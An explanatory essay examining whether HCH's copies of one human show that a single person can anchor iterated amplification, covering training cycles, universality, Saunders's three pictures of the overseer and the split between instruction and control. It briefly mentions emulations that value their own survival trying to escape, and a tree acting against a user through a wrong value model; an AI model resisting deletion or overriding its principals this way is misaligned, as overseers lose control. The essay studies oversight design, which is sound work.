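# Whether HCH's copies of one human show that one person can anchor amplification

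## What HCH and iterated amplification are, and where one human enters them

HCH is a theoretical model in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In the model, a person answers questions by consulting copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". The researcher Paul Christiano proposed the model in January 2016. In 2018 he and two co-authors published iterated amplification, a training method whose limit, under ideal conditions, is HCH.

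HCH and iterated amplification each include one human, and the resulting system may be far more capable than that human. Whether one person's judgement could direct a very large AI system depends in part on what the human does in each definition.

### Hugh and the question-answering machine

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of the 2016 text, starts with a human called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. The imitated Hugh therefore has a machine too, which imitates another Hugh with another machine, and so on. HCH is this whole process, which can be drawn as a tree. Hugh is at the top with the original question, below him is one copy for each question he puts to the machine, and below each copy are the copies it consults. Each node is one act of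 answering. The letter H stands for whoever fills Hugh's place.

Rafael Harth, a commenter on the post, pointed out that this definition covers a family of models that vary in which human is copied and how long each copy may think. If the limit is an hour, no copy in the tree thinks for longer than that, however hard the top question is. A question that needs more thought has to be split into subquestions, which is called decomposition. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done this way, through many short, separate pieces of work that each need little context. HCH's capability is limited by how far that hypothesis holds.

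The definition looks circular, and another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion could ever stop. If Hugh responds to a question by handing it to the machine, his copy will do the same, and so on forever. A user called Vaniver replied that the outcome depends on Hugh's strategy. Suppose Hugh answers whatever he can directly and breaks up anything too complicated before consulting the machine. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that it would follow from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may ask for three simpler ones. A branch ends when a copy receives a lemma simple enough to prove without help, writes out the proof and passes it back up.

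This provably works for chess, an example from Christiano's earlier essay on the same idea, *Implementing our considered judgment*. To learn whether White wins from some position, the person asks, for each move White could make, whether White still wins with Black to play. Checkmates need no further questions. If all the answers one level down are correct, so is the answer above them, and by induction the whole tree is correct (with some care over games that could loop forever). Christiano acknowledges in the essay that most questions do not divide so neatly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the general condition that every subquestion must be a strict reduction of the question it came from. Where people cannot guarantee that, more than one set of answers may satisfy the definition.

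The earlier essay also puts the idea in symbols. Let J be any function from questions to answers, and let R[J] be the function that results when a person answers each question with J available to consult. J reflects that person's considered judgement if J = R[J], meaning that another round of reflection with J's help changes none of the answers. Christiano holds the person and the surroundings fixed, so every answer comes from the same two days of that person's life, replayed with a different question. This is a stronger condition than having one person answer many questions in turn, because the copies all begin from the same state, whereas a person working through the questions gets tired, learns things and changes his mind.

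Christiano calls HCH the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though one with plenty of problems. The intuition is that a tree of copies might reach the conclusions H would reach after thinking for an arbitrarily long time. If a real prediction or learning algorithm replaced the perfect machine, he writes, then in the best case the system would be as capable as that algorithm and would stay aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". HCH can be defined for any human, even a foolish one, but he attaches this condition to his hope for systems that could be built.

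An example in the earlier essay shows why such a proviso is needed. A four-year-old who could consult his own considered judgement about political economy would probably do no better than his first reaction, because he would not know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" An adult with only a few seconds per question would also do badly. Christiano thought there was a good chance that an adult with a few days is past the threshold at which the process starts to work, but he presented this as a hope. He was also unsure whether the human could be cautious and the system still capable, because a more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect that human's interests but also limits what it can do.

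The model described so far is "weak HCH". In a later variant, "strong HCH", the members of the tree can also talk to each other directly and read from and write to a shared memory, as Alex Zhu explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. This changes what the tree can work out, particularly on tasks that require a lot of accumulated knowledge, but it doesn't add a second person.

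### From the model to a training method

Nobody can build HCH, because it requires unlimited perfect copies of a person. Iterated amplification is a way to get something like HCH's output from machine learning. The practical problem behind it is that training needs a signal, some measure of how well a model is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but no person can reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system or for the security of a large computer network.

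In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed building the missing training signal from smaller judgements. Their method uses a human expert H and a model X.

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number k.
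3. H writes an answer to Q in light of the k subanswers.
4. X trains on the pair of Q and H's answer, and so learns to predict the answer directly, without going through the subquestions.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved X.

The authors write Amplify^H(X) for the composite system in the first three steps, H together with several copies of X. The fourth step often goes by the name of distillation, since it packs the work of the whole group into a single model. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the approach, condenses the cycle into one line: A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])). The agent A has an index that goes up with every round, while H has none. The same human stands at the head of every round. (In the 2018 implementation a second model learned to predict H's decisions and took over most of H's work.)

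At the start X answers at random, but H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, X learns those answers too, and so on. At each stage Amplify^H(X) is a little better than X alone, which is enough for the method to work. Even if ten copies working together do only ten per cent better than one, X can still learn from their answers.

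According to the paper, if all goes well, the final model "approximates" an "exponentially large team of copies of H". The team's size grows exponentially with the number of training rounds, assuming that training is perfect and the rounds are separate. After the first round, X does what H would do alone, which is one act of answering. After the second, X reproduces the answer of H assisted by k such models, or 1 + k acts. After the third, it reproduces the answer of H assisted by k models that are each worth 1 + k acts, which makes 1 + k + k². After n rounds the total is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹. With ten subquestions per question and ten rounds, a single answer from X is equivalent to 1,111,111,111 acts of answering by H. If each act took a day, that would be about three million years of one person's work. In the comments on his HCH post, Christiano was asked what a tree of that size could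 achieve. He guessed that it was roughly like starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity, at least in a slightly strengthened version of the model, and added that most people were less optimistic.

Christiano and colleagues treat the decomposition as a way to produce training data, and expect X to reach the same answers in its own, possibly quite different, way. Zhu warns in the FAQ that people very commonly misunderstand the relation between HCH and the trained agents, none of which thinks the way an HCH tree does. They are related through their outputs, as Hubinger (2020) explains most exactly in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. If a model keeps training to imitate a human who has access to that same model, the process tends towards a fixed point, where the model and the assisted human give the same answers. That fixed point is HCH, and the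 process reaches it only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Hubinger adds that whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on "the specific humans used" and on the policy they follow.

In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program took the place of the human, H, on five toy problems. In one, X had to say where an element ends up after many applications of a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items. For an even number of applications, the program asked where the element is after half of them, then asked the same question from that position. Questions about a single application automatically received the correct answer. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, which is good evidence that the cycle can be stable without an external measure of success. The experimenters acknowledge that this is no evidence about people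 in the role of H. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei explain that a real human would have introduced complications, and that such a human must be able to break a piece of a task into clear smaller components and perform very small instances of the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among the techniques that researchers have proposed but not evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says it is an open question which tasks decompose usefully.

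### Two transit designs

For a task with a human in it, Christiano and colleagues imagine a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Training a model to imitate people's verdicts would reproduce verdicts that may be far from the best, and waiting to see how each system turns out would take about ten years per data point. So H breaks the question up. A shortened version of their tree looks like this:

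- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of users does each serve well or badly?
    - How many people are likely to use it?
    - How do average speeds and waiting times compare?
  - Which costs more in total?
    - What will construction cost, judging by comparable projects?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
    - How much should costs today count against costs in the distant future?
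      - What are the rates of return on other uses of the money?
      - How much do we prefer the present to the future for its own sake?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

H's judgement enters this tree at three points. The first is the choice of subquestions. Usefulness, cost and risk are on the list because H thought of them, and if H had left out risk, no copy further down would have received a question about it.

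It enters again at the bottom, where a copy answers without help. Some of these answers are facts that anyone could check, such as the rate of return on a bond. The question about preferring the present to the future is just as small, but looking things up won't settle it, because whoever answers has to say what he cares about.

The third point at which H enters is in weighing the answers. Suppose one design carries more passengers and the other is cheaper and less likely to run into trouble. H then has to decide how to compare the benefits and which risks are acceptable, and the paper calls these value judgements. Copies of H also make such judgements lower in the tree. The copy that reports on usefulness has already weighed a well-served suburb against a neglected one, and the copy above it may see only the result.

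The permutation task involved no trade-offs and could be split into subquestions by a rule, but there is no such rule for the transit designs, and no answer key. According to the 2018 paper, a human must take part because what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H coordinates the copies of X, and exists nowhere else in the training process. H anchors amplification in the sense that the training signal at every level derives from H's judgement.

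The inference from one human in the definition to one person in practice then runs:

1. The definition of HCH uses one human. Every node of the tree is a copy of H.
2. Iterated amplification approximates HCH.
3. Therefore one person can anchor iterated amplification, however capable the resulting system becomes.

The first premise comes directly from the 2016 post, and the second holds to the extent that training approaches Hubinger's ideal conditions. But the conclusion claims more than the two premises support. The definition assumes free, perfect copies of a human who is always in the same state of mind, whereas the conclusion is about an actual person who has to split questions. "Can anchor" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the procedure would run with one person in H's place, or it may mean that the resulting system would deserve trust, which the definition of HCH doesn't address.

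## The view that one person is enough

No author has set out a full argument that a single person can anchor amplification however capable the system becomes. Parts of one exist, mostly in Christiano's writing and in other researchers' disputes with it. Christiano and others have argued directly about how much a tree of copies could do and how able H has to be. The arguments about how well the copies would work together, and about whether one person's judgement is a clearer target than a group's, are reconstructions from remarks made for other purposes.

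The view holds only if one person is sufficient, meaning that the resulting system would deserve trust with nobody else in H's place. A weaker claim is that one person is convenient, because a single H is easier to define or learn from than several.

### Copies with the same aims

Christiano and colleagues find copies of the model X easier to coordinate than a team of people. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to divide into parallel jobs. Because training prepares each copy only to solve the problem it receives, nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences".

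The quoted phrase refers to copies of X. Applying it to copies of H is a reconstruction, though a natural one, since every node in HCH is a copy of H. The argument would then be that large organisations lose much of their effort to disagreements about their purpose, and that an organisation made up of copies of one person would have no such disagreements.

The transit example shows what a tree might gain from this. Suppose one design costs 80 million more to build than the other, and thirty years from now it will bring 300 million in extra benefits and an extra maintenance bill of 200 million. Ann discounts future money at 2 per cent a year and Ben at 6 per cent. The net gain of 100 million is worth about 55 million today to Ann and about 17 million to Ben, so both would reject the more expensive design. But if Ann answers the subquestion about benefits and Ben the one about maintenance,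 Ann reports benefits worth about 166 million today and Ben reports a bill worth about 35 million. The difference of 131 million is well above the extra 80 million in construction costs, so the tree recommends a design that both of its members would reject. A tree of Anns would reject it, provided each applied her usual rate.

Shulman (2010) makes a fuller argument about copies in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which considers a different technology, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Someone could save such an emulation when it is rested and alert, run a copy on a short task, delete the copy, and start the next task with a fresh one. HCH's copies also all begin from one state. Shulman notes that copies' values would normally be expected to diverge as their experiences differ, but copies that agree to be deleted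 after a limited time don't run long enough for that to happen. The result would be any number of workers with "stable identical motivations", who could cooperate even without laws to enforce their agreements. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism.

The consent to deletion is essential, because people with identical preferences can still be in conflict if those preferences are about themselves. Two copies who each want to go on living want different things. Shulman expects emulations who care mainly about their own survival to try to escape, so a superorganism needs founders who would accept deletion, either for the sake of a cause or because they regard a surviving copy as good enough. The definition of HCH has no such requirement. Each copy of H exists to answer one question, and the model simply assumes that he will spend his time on it. (Iterated amplification avoids much of this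 problem, since it copies a model that has learned to predict answers.)

Even if the copies are willing, the argument doesn't show that one person is enough. Ann and Ben could agree on a discount rate of 4 per cent and attach it to every question, which would remove the inconsistency while keeping both of them. The point in the 2018 paper doesn't favour a single H either. If fifty people took turns in H's place, training would still produce one X, and its copies would have no careers or factions to protect.

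Shared aims also make a group of copies effective at whatever the copied person wants, and if that person is wrong about something, the copies will share the error. Shulman writes that copies of one saved state could staff an entire bureaucracy and police force, which might enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". To verify a treaty between two states that distrust each other, he proposes joint inspection teams with copies from each side, in which every member can raise the alarm independently. Outsiders may want someone of their own on the team even when copies of one person have good reason to trust each other.

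### What a tree of non-experts could do

A team can agree on everything and still be incompetent. In 2021, alignment researchers discussing how people might supervise models that know more than they do considered a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows little about law, and his lawyer doesn't know what he wants from the deal. The sceptic who raised the example thought that an owner with legal training would usually get a much better contract than the two of them together, and that centuries of practice had produced no good solution to this problem. He had also seen it with product designers who can't write code and customers who know nothing about mortgages.

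One reply was that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the owner who already knew it. Another participant objected that amplification supplies more copies, each with a short time to think, rather than a year for any one of them. So the hope became that a team of copies of the owner, 2¹⁰⁰ in the example, could draft a contract at least as good as the expert's.

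The example shows an advantage of building the tree from one person, though nobody in the discussion pointed it out. The original difficulty was that different people knew the law and the owner's wishes. In a tree of copies of the owner, the copy who reads up on liability already knows which risks he would rather not bear.

Choosing where to live illustrates the intuition behind the hope. Someone might consider 200 cities, each with 24 neighbourhoods, and care about 24 features of each neighbourhood, such as safety or the price per square foot. That makes 115,200 things to check, which is more than anyone has time for, but copies of that person could check one each. Other copies would combine the reports on each neighbourhood into an overall judgement, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one remained.

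This works because someone can judge the walkability of one neighbourhood without knowing the price of another. Contracts are harder to divide, because a cap on liability in one clause may cancel most of a warranty in another, and a copy who reads only one of the clauses will find nothing wrong with it. The sceptic saw no reason to expect that a tree of copies who each think briefly would do anything like what one person does with a long time to think, and thought the whole idea assumed that problems can be divided. Defenders largely accepted this. They said that the comparison with long thought was only meant to make the hope plausible, and that the safety argument needs a weaker claim, that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert.

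In a comment on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it allowed each person in the tree ten queries and one day of thinking. Christiano replied that a tree of ten levels might get from no calculus to general relativity. He prefaced this guess with "Depends on the human" and assumed that the copies could use pointers, which are references that let them pass on a body of work without reading it all. Cousin_it was doubtful, because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe how people at different levels would typically spend their days, but the thread contains no answer.

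A tree of that size contains about three million years of work, whereas physicists and mathematicians got from the invention of calculus to general relativity in about two and a half centuries, so the tree has plenty of labour. But a physicist builds up a feel for the subject over years and uses all of it at once. Nobody in the tree has more than a day, and whatever a copy learns is lost unless he writes it down in a form that someone equally new to the subject can use within a day. Pointers help with storing and passing on results, but someone still has to understand those results.

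If Christiano's guess is right, one person's knowledge at the start doesn't severely limit what the system can eventually do. This is the capability argument's most direct support for the view that one person is enough. The argument doesn't show that one person is better than several, because a tree with a physicist at some nodes and a lawyer at others could divide problems in the same way and would start with more knowledge. It also doesn't show that the result would be safe. A person who lived for 10,000 years might end up with aims that his younger self would reject, and dividing those years among copies doesn't remove that possibility.

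### How able H has to be

The guess about general relativity depends on a more general idea, that reasoning ability has a threshold. A reasoner above it can in principle work out anything, and extra talent only makes the process faster, while more time doesn't much help a reasoner below it. According to Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's research agenda, Christiano thinks that chimpanzees are below the threshold and that most humans past a certain level of intelligence are above it. The FAQ estimates that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years of reflection, starting from 2,000 years and multiplying by a hundred three times. In a tree with ten queries per person and a day for each person, thirteen levels would supply about three billion years. If the threshold exists and reflection can be divided up like this, a less gifted H only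 requires a few more levels, which the definition of HCH already allows.

Others doubt that such a threshold exists within the human range. They point out that a few people understand things that nearly everyone else seems unable to learn. The usual reply is that most people could learn them too but would take much longer, though nobody can test this over two billion years.

Christiano tried to make the idea precise in *Towards formalizing universality*, an essay that asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. Its central notion compares two sets of beliefs, E₁ and E₂, from the standpoint of an evaluator whose own beliefs are E. E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

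E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Suppose the evaluator learns that E₁ puts the chance of an accident at 70 per cent and E₂ puts it at 20 per cent. If E₁ dominates, the evaluator will also put the chance at about 70 per cent, because E₁ already takes into account anything useful in E₂. A question-answering system is universal if, given enough resources, its stated beliefs dominate any beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to any given computation, such as a trained neural network. A universal supervisor would be hard to deceive because, from the evaluator's standpoint, the network's beliefs would add nothing useful to the supervisor's.

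One of the essay's examples shows why H might not have to know much. A program makes good predictions because it contains the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. H has never met Bob, but a tree of copies of H can work through the program's deductions, check how well the rule fits past records, and use Bayes' theorem to conclude that the rule is probably true. The tree can then draw the same conclusions as the program, and each copy only has to check a small inference. The example becomes harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom, because the tree must then find out which facts about atoms amount to facts about Bob. Christiano doubted that any of the procedures he listed would be universal without additional mechanisms.

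Christiano made a related point about values in a question-and-answer session with readers. He thinks H makes fairly few value judgements, because most are left to the process that H helps build. H therefore doesn't need exceptional creativity or wisdom, only the ability to help build a process that responds appropriately to evidence. This is a weaker requirement than in his 2016 post, where he hoped for alignment if the human was prudent and wise. It is also the best argument anyone has given that an ordinary person would be enough.

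His questioner objected that when H can reply in free text, every decision contains an implicit value judgement, whether or not anyone asked for one. The transit tree supports the objection. Someone who lists usefulness and cost but leaves out risk has judged what matters, even if he thinks he has only been organising the work.

A further difficulty is that the H Christiano had in mind in his own reply was a process with outside contractors, people who coach them and discuss difficult cases, and monitoring for systematic differences between what the contractors do and what the developers want. Low demands on any one person are reasonable when other people are checking the work, but they are harder to justify for someone who works alone, and Christiano does not claim that they are reasonable in that case.

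The universality essay also limits what a single H could establish. Dominance is relative to an evaluator, which Christiano illustrates with debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A debate he judges himself may be universal from his perspective, but one that Alice judges can't be unless he believes she knows everything he knows. The same would apply to a tree of copies of Alice. She might be right to trust it, while someone who knows things she doesn't would still have reason to withhold trust. Christiano accepts that, similarly, engineers at Google may believe their AI serves its users well while a user with different beliefs may disagree.

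He also did not expect universality from a person who would respond to any input. Arbitrary complex inputs are likely to lead a human to behave badly, so he imagined restricting H to inputs that a person can handle reasonably. But people can use some of what they know only when they can look at a lot of material at once. The restriction would remove that knowledge from the tree, so the H who is safe to copy may be less able than the person the developers picked.

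### One person's judgement as a target

The remaining argument is that a single person gives the system a definite standard to match. Christiano valued HCH partly because it is "easy to specify very precisely"; the rest of the argument is a reconstruction. Once someone has specified the person, the starting state and the time allowed, there is a fact about what that person would answer. A group has no judgement of its own until it chooses a rule for combining its members' answers, and different rules give different results.

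Splitting questions makes this problem worse. Suppose three planners agree that the city should build a line only if it is useful and affordable.

| | Useful? | Affordable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Planner 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The city builds the line if the planners vote on each subquestion and combine the results, but not if they vote directly on the final question. This is called the discursive dilemma, and it could arise at every level of a tree of questions. If copies of one planner fill every node, nobody has to decide which questions to put to a vote.

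However, one person does not always have a single considered judgement. If Hugh only relays the machine's answers, R[J] = J for every J, so any set of answers counts as his considered judgement. More careful people can have a similar problem. In a comment on the HCH post, cousin_it suggested that one solution might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that unending chains of questions leave more than one solution, and he thought it would take work to rule out the bad ones. In the universality essay, he also declines to claim that there is a unique answer to what a human "really" believes, because different reasonable methods would attribute different beliefs to the same person.

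Fixing a group's members and voting rule makes the group just as definite as one person, and its considered judgement then satisfies the same equation. Starting with one person makes a specification easier to write because there is no voting rule to choose, but it is still a choice about how to weigh people's judgements. It gives one person's judgement full weight and everyone else's none, and the specification contains no reason why the others should accept that.

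One participant in the 2021 discussion argued that aligning AI with one randomly chosen person would probably turn out reasonably well and would remove nearly all of the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought the values that separate a good outcome from a disaster are so obvious that people rarely think of them as moral questions. For example, practically everyone would object to an AI system that killed humanity as a side effect of making paperclips, or that flooded a room to fill a cauldron. Another participant replied that people also disagree about things like abortion without either side having made a mistake, and that on these questions it matters a great deal whose answers a system learns.

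Both of them may be right, since one person could be enough to prevent a catastrophe and still be a poor authority on abortion. This argument comes closer than the others to showing that one person is enough, but it concerns only what that person wants, and amplification also has to preserve those wants throughout the tree. A copy asked "What is the fastest way to fill this cauldron?" has the same obvious values as everyone else but may not think to mention that the floor should stay dry.

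## The view that "one human" stands for any fixed source of judgement

In the arguments for a single person, H is always a human being with aims and abilities. On a more formal reading, H is a slot in a formula, and "one human" means only that the same thing fills the slot at every node. That thing could be a person, a voting committee, a pool of contractors who take turns, or a rulebook. If this reading is right, the definition of HCH is no evidence either way about how many people amplification needs.

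### H as a function

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* has a formula of this kind. (Ought was a research organisation that studied factored cognition.) An instance of H receives a task x and may call further instances, up to a limit of n calls in total:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

HCH is the limiting case in which n is unbounded. H is just something that returns a result when an algorithm calls it with a task.

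A 2025 post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is more explicit. It concerns debate, and in particular how a debate could tolerate a small share of wrong answers from its human judge. The post models the human as

H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H returns a distribution because people are unpredictable, and the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. A separate object, M, is the procedure that decides when to consult H and what to do with the replies. M is typically a tree of questions, with H at the leaves. M can query H but can't look inside it, and the claim that researchers would have to defend is that M(H), the procedure together with its source of answers, is safe.

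Several quite different things have this form. Take the question "Is a ten-minute wait for a bus acceptable?"

- One person is in two minds and says yes nine times out of ten.
- A pool has ten members, nine of whom always say yes and one of whom always says no. A random member answers.
- A committee of three takes a majority vote, and each member independently says yes nine times out of ten. The committee says yes about 97 per cent of the time.
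- A rulebook contains the line "Waits of up to twelve minutes are acceptable", so the answer is always yes.

On this question, the wavering person and the divided pool are the same function, so even a million queries from M would not reveal which of them was answering.

Other work on debate uses the same device. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), M represents a plan or a set of instructions in ordinary language, and each query to the oracle (a source of answers that M can consult) represents a request for human judgement on one question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses an oracle to model both human judgement and "other types of responses from nature". A reply under UK AISI's post suggests that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes give more accurate answers than the usual H, and the notation would not have to change if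 a team replaced H.

HCH differs from these models in that its H splits questions and combines answers as well as answering at the leaves, so H does part of what the debate papers assign to M. But this only makes H a more complicated function, which takes a question and some subanswers and returns either another subquestion or a final answer.

Christiano and colleagues had already used H for both a human and a program, since the H in their 2018 experiments was hand-written code. Training called this program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. For one task, finding the shortest route through a network, the program even made random choices. To name the first stop on the way from x to y, it queried the model for a candidate. Then it either queried the model again or picked a random neighbour of x, and if both candidates were next to x, it kept the one closer to y. The training cycle ran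 even though the program had no routes built into it, so the procedure can run without a person.

### Bob, the table and the manual

Whether to trust HCH's result depends heavily on what fills the human's role. The alignment researcher William Saunders described three ways to imagine the human in HCH, each with its own reason for thinking the system might be safe.

In the picture he calls Mechanical Turk, after the online marketplace for small jobs, a worker called Bob receives a question, thinks for a short time, sends subquestions to other workers and writes an answer. The case for safety depends on Bob meaning well, thinking in human concepts and communicating in ordinary language that other people can monitor.

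In the Lookup Table picture, a safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible queries that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each query, the team also writes the subquestions to ask and some simple code to combine the answers. The "human" at each node is not Bob but a program that finds the right row.

The Overseer's Manual picture includes Bob again. Alice's team has written a manual on how to split questions safely, and Bob studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. The team has run many trials with people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do with any question. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody could list every ten-word English sentence next to its German translation, but people can learn to translate any such sentence. Bob similarly stands in for a table that would be too long to write.

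The idea of replacing a person with a lookup table follows from Christiano's proposal to restrict H to inputs that a person can handle. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt one copy, who could then pass it on to others, so each copy would see only inputs from a small, fixed set. Saunders's earlier post *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs is every possible two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ is roughly every seven-word phrase. Because the set is finite, developers could in principle record what the human does with each input and then use the record instead. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that a tree of these restricted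 humans could do it.

He thinks the Mechanical Turk picture leaves out most of what could make HCH safe. As the tree grows, well-meaning workers might hand control to some unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. In one of his examples, Bob is asked "What action does the user want me to take?" and might split the question into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The resulting action is the best one according to an approximate model of the user, so if the model is wrong, it may be an action the user would have wanted to prevent. Alice's team can warn about this in the manual, whereas good intentions alone might not lead Bob to notice the problem.

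In the Manual picture, every node may be a copy of one man, Bob, but the judgement that is supposed to make the system safe comes from Alice's team. Bob produces the training signal, but it derives from decisions the team made before he arrived, so the anchor here is mostly the team.

Wei Dai, another researcher, objected that using the table and the manual removes a reason people had been optimistic about Christiano's approach. Daniel Dewey had argued that a system that learns to reason in ways humans endorse should cope better with unanticipated problems than one whose designers must find and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. Dai asked whether the researchers would again have to find and solve all of those problems in advance if Bob only unpacks a table.

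Saunders partly agreed. A team that writes a table needs some way, possibly a resource-intensive one, of resolving all its mistakes. Bob with a manual can do a little better, since he can recognise a typing error in a question and still answer correctly, though he can't notice much if he sees only a few words at a time. Saunders also pointed out that a table can be enormous, which leaves room to make it more robust. The team could automatically add a misspelt version of every question, or a thousand different checks for signs that something has gone wrong. He thought the problem might be easier than designing a reliable reasoner from first principles, but still difficult.

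His reply works best for mistakes that follow a pattern. A program can generate millions of misspellings, but the thousand checks would still come from Alice's team, so they would probably miss whatever the team had never considered. A human who sees the whole question might catch such a problem through common sense, which was Dewey's reason for optimism. A rulebook fits the formula as well as a person does, but most of the original reasons for trusting HCH were reasons to trust a person.

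### Four jobs for one human

The phrase "a single human" can refer to at least four roles in amplification:

- the person who answers at the nodes
- the person who writes the instructions for answering
- the person who asks the question at the top
- the person who may correct the process or stop it.

Hugh seems to hold all four roles when he consults his machine. He asks the question, his copies answer it in whatever way he would think best, and presumably he can switch the machine off. A city that wanted help choosing between its two transit designs might divide these roles among different people. The mayor asks which design is better. A contractor answers the training questions, and the model learns from her alone. Transport economists and safety researchers write the manual she follows, with instructions to discount future money at 4 per cent and always to ask about risks. The city council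 can suspend the process, reject the recommendation or order a new manual. The contractor is the only human who answers at a node, but she has less say over the outcome than anyone else involved.

A system with one principal could just as well be trained on data from many people. A rich man who wants an AI system for his own purposes could hire a thousand people to answer questions, all following instructions he wrote, and keep sole authority to shut the system down.

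Christiano divides some of these roles. In an exchange with Dai, he said that humans have two distinct roles in amplification, training the system to reason in the right way and being the users whose wishes the finished system serves. He usually imagines the trainer, or overseer, as someone like an engineer at Google and the user as someone like a visitor to google.com. During training, the overseer asks what the agent should do for its particular customer, and the system learns to answer that question. Dai pointed out that an earlier essay of Christiano's mentions only one human, who appears to train the agent, be obeyed by it and supply its preferences. Christiano replied that these didn't have to be the same person, but he accepted that a system loyal to its overseer serves the user well only if the overseer has suitable motives.

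Dai then asked what such a customer could demand. Google would presumably not let a visitor read the source code, modify the agent or halt it. So the user asks the questions while the company keeps the power to correct the system, and the user has to rely on the company as well as the software. The drawback of dividing the roles is that each division adds a person or organisation that someone else has to trust.

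The distinction that matters for authority is between one human stakeholder and several. Critch and Krueger (2020) draw it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they classify the delegation of tasks to AI systems by the number of stakeholders and the number of systems. For example, "single/single" delegation has one of each, and "multi/single" has several stakeholders who share one system. The stakeholders they count are the system's principals, the people on whose behalf it works. The contractor who answers questions about bus routes is not a principal merely because the model imitates her.

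Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is well enough aligned and organised internally for an AI system to model it as one human. They leave open when this is the case. They also doubt that a single stakeholder would stay single for long. Outsiders would want a share of control over a powerful system, and its creators, who had acted as one while building it, might find that they disagree about what to use it for.

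They separate two powers that the definition of HCH doesn't mention. Instruction is the ability to tell a system what to do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command when the normal ways of understanding and instructing the system fail, for instance by unplugging it. Control has to be able to override instruction. In the transit case, the economists and the mayor instruct, and the council controls.

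This is all consistent with the definition of HCH, which requires the same H at every node but doesn't specify who writes H's instructions, who benefits from the answers or who may stop the process. The definition therefore doesn't imply that the system has one principal. It doesn't imply a team either, since a woman who writes her own instructions, answers her own questions and can stop the process herself also satisfies it. If "one human" means "one function", the definition implies that amplification needs a fixed source of judgement, but not that a single human can anchor it. Whether a particular person or committee is a good enough source depends on facts about them that aren't in the definition.

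### What a group has to keep fixed

The weak point of this view is that a source of judgement can be fixed without being consistent. The arguments for copies of one person relied on the copies having the same aims and habits, so that their answers fit together. H: X → ΔY records how likely each answer to each question is, but not whether the answers to different questions are consistent.

Suppose Ann and Ben, whose discount rates are 2 and 6 per cent, form a pool, and each subquestion about the more expensive transit design goes to one of them at random. One time in four, Ann gets the question about benefits and Ben the one about maintenance, and the tree's answer is to approve the design that both of them would reject. This happens even though the pool is a valid function from questions to distributions.

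One remedy is to choose one of the two at random at the start and send that person every question, in which case the tree never approves the design. Another is to put each question to the pool many times and average the answers. The benefits would then come to about 109 million and the maintenance to about 73 million, leaving 36 million, well short of the extra 80 million in construction costs. Averaging works here because the answers are amounts of money. When the answers are yes or no, a majority vote on each part can still contradict the majority's view of the whole, as it did for the three planners.

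People in a pool may also use the same words differently. A commenter on Saunders's three pictures worried that small differences in how people understand a question could accumulate as it passes down the tree, as in a game of Chinese whispers, especially in the Mechanical Turk case. If one worker takes "affordable" to mean "within this year's budget" and another takes it to mean "worth the money", the combined result can be wrong even if each answers correctly. Saunders agreed that this needed attention and suggested that a manual could include definitions and examples, and that the people writing a table could coordinate.

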